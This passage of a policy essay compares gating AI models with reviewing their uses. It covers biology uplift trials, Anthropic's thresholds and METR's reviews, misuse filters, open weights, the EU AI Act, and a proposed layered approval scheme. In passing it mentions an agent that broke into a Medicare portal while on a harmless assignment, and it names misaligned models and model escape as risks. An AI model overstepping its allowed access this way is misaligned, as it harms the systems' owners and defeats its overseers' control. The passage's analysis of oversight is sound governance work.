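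A test can also be too far removed from what people fear. Most of Anthropic's biology tests involve planning and computer work, but someone who wants to make a weapon has to work with living material. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some without. Both groups had little experience, with average scores of 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale that covered techniques such as pipetting and growing cells. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether people completed the tasks.

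This is reassuring, but a trial of that size could easily miss a moderate effect. If one novice in ten would succeed alone and a model doubled that rate, the trial, with about 76 people in each group, would detect the difference only about 40 percent of the time.

Models helped novices much more with work at a computer than with lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to a model raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, although it made no clear difference on one long virology exercise. The computer and lab results can both be right, because handling cells is hard to learn from text.

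The laboratory result is also dated. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which were more than six months old when the study came out in February 2026. By June, Anthropic was much less sure that its newest model was below the higher threshold. A trial like this takes months because it requires recruiting novices and running a laboratory, and the developer may have released several new models by the time it ends. A gate that relied on such trials would always judge a new model by results from an older one. The trial is good evidence that a lack of hands-on skill was an obstacle in 2025, but it can't show how much of an obstacle it would be for novices using Mythos 5.2.

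### Developers as their own judges

Anthropic writes its thresholds, chooses most of the tests and decides whether a model has passed. It can also change the thresholds, and by the end of May 2026 it had reworded CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The earlier wording covered models that could help "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one covers models that could replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but in June it put Mythos 5 below the new threshold while saying that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model with that ability might well have crossed the threshold under the earlier wording.

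The threshold for AI research has caused a similar argument. A model crosses it if, for example, AI doubles the pace of Anthropic's progress for a sustained period. Anthropic says this hasn't happened. METR, which evaluates frontier models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)). Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three. He objected when the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.9 from 2, so whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold depends on who is judging.

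METR also reviewed the company's claim that misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophe. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

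Anthropic had the right to veto that review but didn't use it. When METR tested Opus 5.5 before release, it had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary. METR (2026) notes that the work was not meant to check whether the company had complied with any threshold. The terms have since improved. For the November review, Anthropic could black out confidential information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Outside evaluators also now work inside the company with access similar to employees'. This makes it harder for Anthropic to hide a bad result, but nothing suggests that the evaluators can stop a release.

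### Closing the gate until the filters improve

A gate also withholds benefits from people who would do no harm. Anthropic knew that blocking almost all biology questions in Fable 5 would frustrate legitimate users, but it launched the model that way because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. Programmers could use the model immediately, but a weaker model answered the blocked questions, such as a student's question about cells.

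More precise filters don't fully solve this problem, because useful biology can look dangerous. Scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocked work on toxins would have hindered their research.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson quotes his explanation that the classifiers fell short of "the standard that we believe more capable models require". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

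The pause is a gate on the model, but the condition for lifting it concerns uses. Before Anthropic releases its new models, it has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't have to make the models less capable. Until then everybody has to wait, including a hospital that only wants clearer discharge letters and would never have set off a filter.

If the filters are weak enough for attackers to get past, blocking a subject wouldn't keep its dangerous parts out of reach, so the pause is easier to defend than blocking biology questions was. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the filters are that weak or how good they must become, and Anthropic will decide when they are good enough.

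### How gates compare with committees

A gate's greatest strength is that it covers every use of a model, including those that nobody would ever declare, while a dual-use committee sees only the projects referred to it. But a company's gate covers only its own models. Anthropic may also skip its most demanding tests for models that it doesn't think advance the frontier, so someone must first judge whether a model does. Its thresholds concern only catastrophes, so a wrong dose in a discharge letter would never count against a model.

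Gates are consistent in that every customer gets the same decision on the same model. But the experts who inform that decision can disagree as much as biology reviewers do, as the chemists' ratings of Mythos 5.1 show. Each developer also sets its own thresholds, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models while following their own rules. American universities, by contrast, apply the same federal policy, though it is vague.

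Gates are less independent than the committees. Most members of a university's committee may work for the university, but the government wrote the rules, and the funding agency can disagree with the committee's decision. Anthropic is accountable mainly to itself. The state laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes it riskier to ignore a threshold but not to write a lenient one.

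The power to refuse release is strong, but it belongs to the wrong party, the developer. A developer can withhold a model from everyone without asking permission, and Anthropic has now shown that it will give up sales to do so. Anthropic also announced its decision publicly, while the US health department has never published the one proposal that its P3CO review stopped completely. But no American statute requires a developer to get approval before release, so a rival that thinks its own filters are good enough can release its model.

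### Once the weights are public

Almost all of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards and retrain their copy until it stops refusing.

A developer therefore can't publish a model's weights on condition that people use them safely. It has to judge the model as the most dangerous user would run it, without filters and probably with better tools and more time than the testers had. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 would fail that test. The company could offer the public Fable 5, which has the same abilities behind filters, only because it kept the weights.

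After publication the gate has no further effect, and use-specific review works only where an institution can still inspect its own staff's computers.

Neither approach applies to a developer in a country that requires no gate. If such a developer publishes an equally capable model four months after Anthropic holds one back, the refusal has delayed access to that capability by four months. If hospitals and software companies don't use that time to repair their systems, harmless users have gone without the model for nothing, and attackers still get an unfiltered one.

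## How could model gates and use review work together?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for both models and uses. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the law sorts AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Most of the rules on high-risk uses don't apply yet.

### Europe's two layers

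A company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market has to keep records of how it trained and tested the model, in case regulators ask for them. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, it must also tell companies that build on the model what the model can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A company that publishes the weights under a free licence doesn't have to keep those records or inform those companies, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

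That label applies to the most advanced models. Their developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). Developers don't need official approval before releasing a model, so this layer, like the American state laws, is weaker than a licence.

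The second layer covers "high-risk" uses. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls within one of eight areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, having a person check the output doesn't change a system's classification. But US agencies have removed the high-impact label from some systems because the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

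Under the Act, a system's provider, the company that puts it on the market or into service, can claim an exemption for a system in one of the eight areas if it poses no significant risk. The provider must write down its assessment beforehand and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration but kept these duties. New York's employers file nothing comparable when they decide their hiring software is exempt.

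The second layer consists mostly of general rules, not reviews. Of the eight areas, only biometrics can currently require an assessment by an outside body, and providers in the other areas assess their own systems. Biological research isn't one of the eight, so if the virology laboratory connected a model to its sequence-design software, nothing in this layer would send the plan to a reviewer. Within the AI Act, only the duties on model providers address the danger that led the United States to set up dual-use committees.

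### How information reaches the hospital

Suppose a hospital buys software that ranks job applicants. A software company built it on a second company's chat system, which runs on a third company's model. Hiring falls within one of the eight areas, so the software company must make its product meet the high-risk rules, and it needs information about the model to do that. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, it must therefore agree in writing with its suppliers on the information, technical access and help they will provide.

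But the software company may have no contract with the model's developer, and the developer may not know that anyone is using its model for hiring. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) compares two solutions. Every supplier could report directly to the software company, or each company could get information from its own supplier and pass it on. Schnurr prefers the second because it relies on existing contracts. However, the Act mentions only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system and largely leaves open how these duties pass further up the chain.

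Suppliers also have secrets to protect. Schnurr suggests that they publish general facts, share test results under confidentiality agreements, and show the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, only to a regulator or a trusted third party. The last option would suit a hospital's review committee, which needs to know whether a model's safeguards work but not how to defeat them. The Act has no separate legal basis for this option yet.

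An agent that searches the web while it works adds suppliers that nobody planned for. The owner of a search engine may never learn that a hiring agent used it. Schnurr would limit the duties to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. This would keep hiring rules from applying to every web service, but the software company would still be responsible for risks it can't get information about. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which may well prefer narrow duties.

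Regulators can demand more information about the model. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system without it, the Commission's AI Office must supply whatever the office considers relevant within 30 days, according to the European Commission's *Article 75* page. The software company can also complain to the Commission if the model's developer fails to meet its duties.

### When the purpose changes

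The hospital might instead buy a general chat assistant to draft letters, and its personnel office might later use it to rank job applicants. The hospital would then become the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The assistant's original provider would have to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the hospital access for testing. The July amendments spelled out these three requirements.

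The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause is easy to write, so cautious suppliers will probably include it. But according to the law firm Freshfields, under the draft guidelines a provider can't keep its system out of the high-risk class merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service, because its instructions, advertising and technical documents count too. So a company could not easily market an assistant to personnel departments while disclaiming that use. A hospital that acts on its own initiative, however, could end up with a provider's duties and no help from the supplier, and might not realise that a few new prompts had changed its legal position.

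The law is more lenient about changes to the model itself. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and its duties then cover only the modification.

### What applies now

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | First prohibitions |
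| August 2, 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines |
| December 2, 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the eight areas |
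| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The July amendments postponed the rules for the eight areas by 16 months, partly because technical standards weren't ready. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, according to European Parliament Research. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time. That seems largely right, since the amendments trimmed some duties but left most of the high-risk rules in place.

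Europe therefore enforces its prohibitions and its rules on models, but its rules on high-risk systems are delayed. We can't yet tell from experience whether the two layers work well together. Even after the new dates, a high-risk system already on the market doesn't have to meet the rules until its design changes significantly. It will be hard to judge what counts as a significant change in software whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

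### Five decisions

The following sequence is a construction from several laws, policies and proposals, none of which contains all of it.

1. Is the model safe enough to use or release, whatever people say they want it for?
2. Does the law forbid the proposed use outright?
3. Does the use belong to a class that already has standing approval?
4. If it doesn't, will a committee approve it, and on what conditions?
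5. Do random audits confirm what operators said when they claimed standing approval?

The gate in the first decision covers dangers that a declared purpose does not limit, such as theft of the weights, a model that escapes control, or expert help with a weapon for someone who lies about their purpose. It draws on the developers' own capability thresholds and the EU's duties on models with systemic risk. The exception that Wang, Selbst and colleagues make for severe harms also supports it. The developer would have to pass the gate before any test in which the model could reach the internet, and again before release. Regulating the whole company, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would help cover models the company never releases.

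Prohibitions come next, so that no reviewer has to weigh the benefits of something the law has ruled out. The American biology policy of July 2026 puts a ban above its review board in this way. Europe's new ban on intimate images shows how to divide a prohibition between provider and user. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended for such images, or by leaving out reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. A user breaks it only by making the images on purpose. Someone who edits holiday photos with a poorly safeguarded system therefore doesn't break the ban, though the system's provider may.

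Most uses would then go ahead under standing approval, with fixed conditions and no application. The IEEE Spectrum proposal has a similar lowest tier, and NIH's draft biosafety policy would let one committee member clear some low-risk projects. The conditions should limit a system's tools and access as well as its purpose, because the agent that broke into the Medicare portal had a harmless assignment. One class of uses might cover software that drafts text for a named person to sign and can't send messages or run code.

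A committee would review only the few uses that need hazardous abilities, such as designing genetic sequences or attacking power grids in authorised tests. It would read the plan for each project, as a university's dual-use committee does. Biology committees get their authority from grant conditions, and vetted access could serve the same purpose. The developer would keep the abilities blocked until the customer showed the committee's approval. Anthropic and the US government already jointly review applications for the highest level of cybersecurity access.

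The last decision is modelled on the negative attestations in American biology and Europe's register of exempt systems. An operator that uses a risky tool but claims standing approval would sign a statement of its reasons, and an authority would audit a random sample of these statements. If 1 percent of the statements were false, and auditors recognised every false one they checked, 500 audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The chance is about the same for 50,000 statements as for a million, so the authority could measure the problem with relatively few audits.

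Deterring people takes more audits, because each dishonest operator cares only about their own chance of being picked. With a million statements, 500 audits would give that operator a 1 in 2,000 chance. With 50,000 statements, the chance would be 1 in 100, which is a good reason to ask for statements only where a deployment has risky tools.

### The three customers

The hospital's discharge letters would have standing approval as long as a doctor signed each one and the software could read only the records it needed. The hospital wouldn't have to apply or sign a statement. If it later let the software order drugs, the approval would end.

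The hospital's position is less certain under European law. Under the amended definition of a safety component, software meant only to save time has no safety function. But a component of a regulated product still counts as a safety component if its failure endangers health, and a wrong dose in a discharge letter could do that. If a standing approval named discharge letters, the hospital would not have to argue about whether its software is a safety component.

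The virology laboratory could use the model to read papers and analyse data without asking anyone. The committee would have to approve the project before the laboratory could connect the model to its sequence-design software. The committee would ask what the designs were for, whether a safer method would answer the question, and who could see the results. After approval, the developer would unlock the sequence work for named staff and keep logs.

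The anonymous subscriber would get ordinary help, with the hazardous abilities blocked. There would be no project to review and no statement to audit, so the design would rely mostly on the gate, the filters and the developer's monitoring. The prohibitions would also apply, if investigators could identify the subscriber.

### Who should decide

Developers have to run many of the tests because they have the model first. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models asks them to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must also get enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). This makes it harder for a company to claim that a failure was nobody's job. But the company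 still isn't independent, so a public authority should set the thresholds or at least approve them.

A sector regulator is the natural choice for standing approvals because it knows its field. Europe divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, but national authorities keep areas such as critical infrastructure and the courts, and they also supervise the company's outside customers. A problem with a hospital's chat assistant could therefore involve both. If the national authority asks the AI Office to act against the assistant's provider, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

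Hazardous projects need an independent board that doesn't depend on applicants for business. The amended AI Act has a useful arrangement for high-risk systems that fall under the AI Office and need outside assessment. The provider pays the assessor, but the Commission appoints it and can remove it. Employers in New York, by contrast, choose their own auditors.

None of these bodies is well placed to refuse the government. O'Keefe (2026) proposes giving Congress that power in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a commentary published by the research institute LawAI. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases" in which AI would be illegal by default. These might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. To deploy a system for one of these uses, the president would send Congress a plan describing the system,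 its safeguards and test results, its permitted users and purposes, and the changes allowed later. Congress would negotiate and then vote on an ordinary bill for that one deployment. Officials who wilfully broke the ban, and suppliers who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe starts with the government's human staff, who limit what a president can do. Soldiers and civil servants can refuse an unlawful order, and they may fear prosecution if they obey. An AI system might obey every order while doing the work of a whole department. The Senate confirms senior officials but not every clerk, because one clerk can do only limited harm. Software that replaces all the clerks matters at least as much as the person in charge. O'Keefe imagines a system that merges data from many agencies, spots possible crimes and recommends prosecutions. It could find thousands of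 real offences, but a malicious government could use it only against its opponents.

A general law can't anticipate every design choice in such a system, while a legislature can more easily judge one finished plan. O'Keefe would exempt work that doesn't need this scrutiny. Congress would approve some classes of systems in advance, possibly including narrow AI, and would allow testing and development so that agencies had something specific to propose.

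O'Keefe accepts the concern that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI, but argues that an automated executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous. He notes that early Congresses set even the number of troops and their daily rations. A new research office, with separate staff for the majority and the minority, would supply the expertise. These are good reasons for some outside check, but they don't show that a divided Congress would act in time. Because the default is a ban, gridlock would block useful systems along with dangerous ones.

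Withdrawing an approval could be harder still, because Congress would have to pass another law, which the president could veto. O'Keefe suggests expiry dates for particularly risky systems, but they should probably be standard. With that change, the proposal suits a handful of government uses that threaten people's liberty. It would also have put the question of surveilling Americans, part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, before elected legislators instead of leaving it to a contract. An act of Congress would be too slow for a hospital or a university.

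### Costs, delays and gaps

A system with two layers costs more to run than either layer alone. Schnurr warns that if suppliers find their duties uncertain or excessive, they may stop selling to high-risk customers, and patients could lose useful medical tools. Schnurr would let suppliers decline any request that isn't necessary for a specific legal duty. Standard contract terms, which the AI Office may write, would also help small companies that can't afford to negotiate each agreement. In the combined design, standing approval means most users don't have to go to the committee, and screening only risky tools would keep its caseload manageable.

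Delays would mainly affect projects like the virologist's. The committee should have a deadline, like the American biology board's 90 days, and the law should specify what happens if the committee misses it. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would reward an understaffed committee for doing nothing. It would be safer to keep the hazardous ability blocked, let the rest of the project continue, and publish how often the committee is late.

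Duplicated duties are a more serious complaint. The virologist might have to describe the same work to a biosafety committee, a dual-use committee, an AI board and the model's developer. The EU met this problem early, and its July amendments moved machinery largely out of the AI Act and into the law on machines. They also let the Commission limit some duties where product law gives equal protection, and require it to specify those cases by August 2027. The virologist could avoid most of the repetition if all four bodies accepted one application and each reviewed only the part it is responsible for. The university's committee could also make the AI decision itself if one of its members understood the software.

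Merging the reviews completely would be risky, because each body might assume another had checked. The hospital might assume the developer has tested the model for medical errors, while the developer assumes the hospital will. An approval should therefore list the safeguards it relies on and who maintains them. If the hospital's approval depended on a filter in the model, the developer would have to warn the hospital before changing the filter.

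That remedy doesn't work for open-weight models, because a developer that finds a flaw can't make people replace their copies. The developer also couldn't keep sequence design blocked on a laboratory's own copy until the committee had approved the project.
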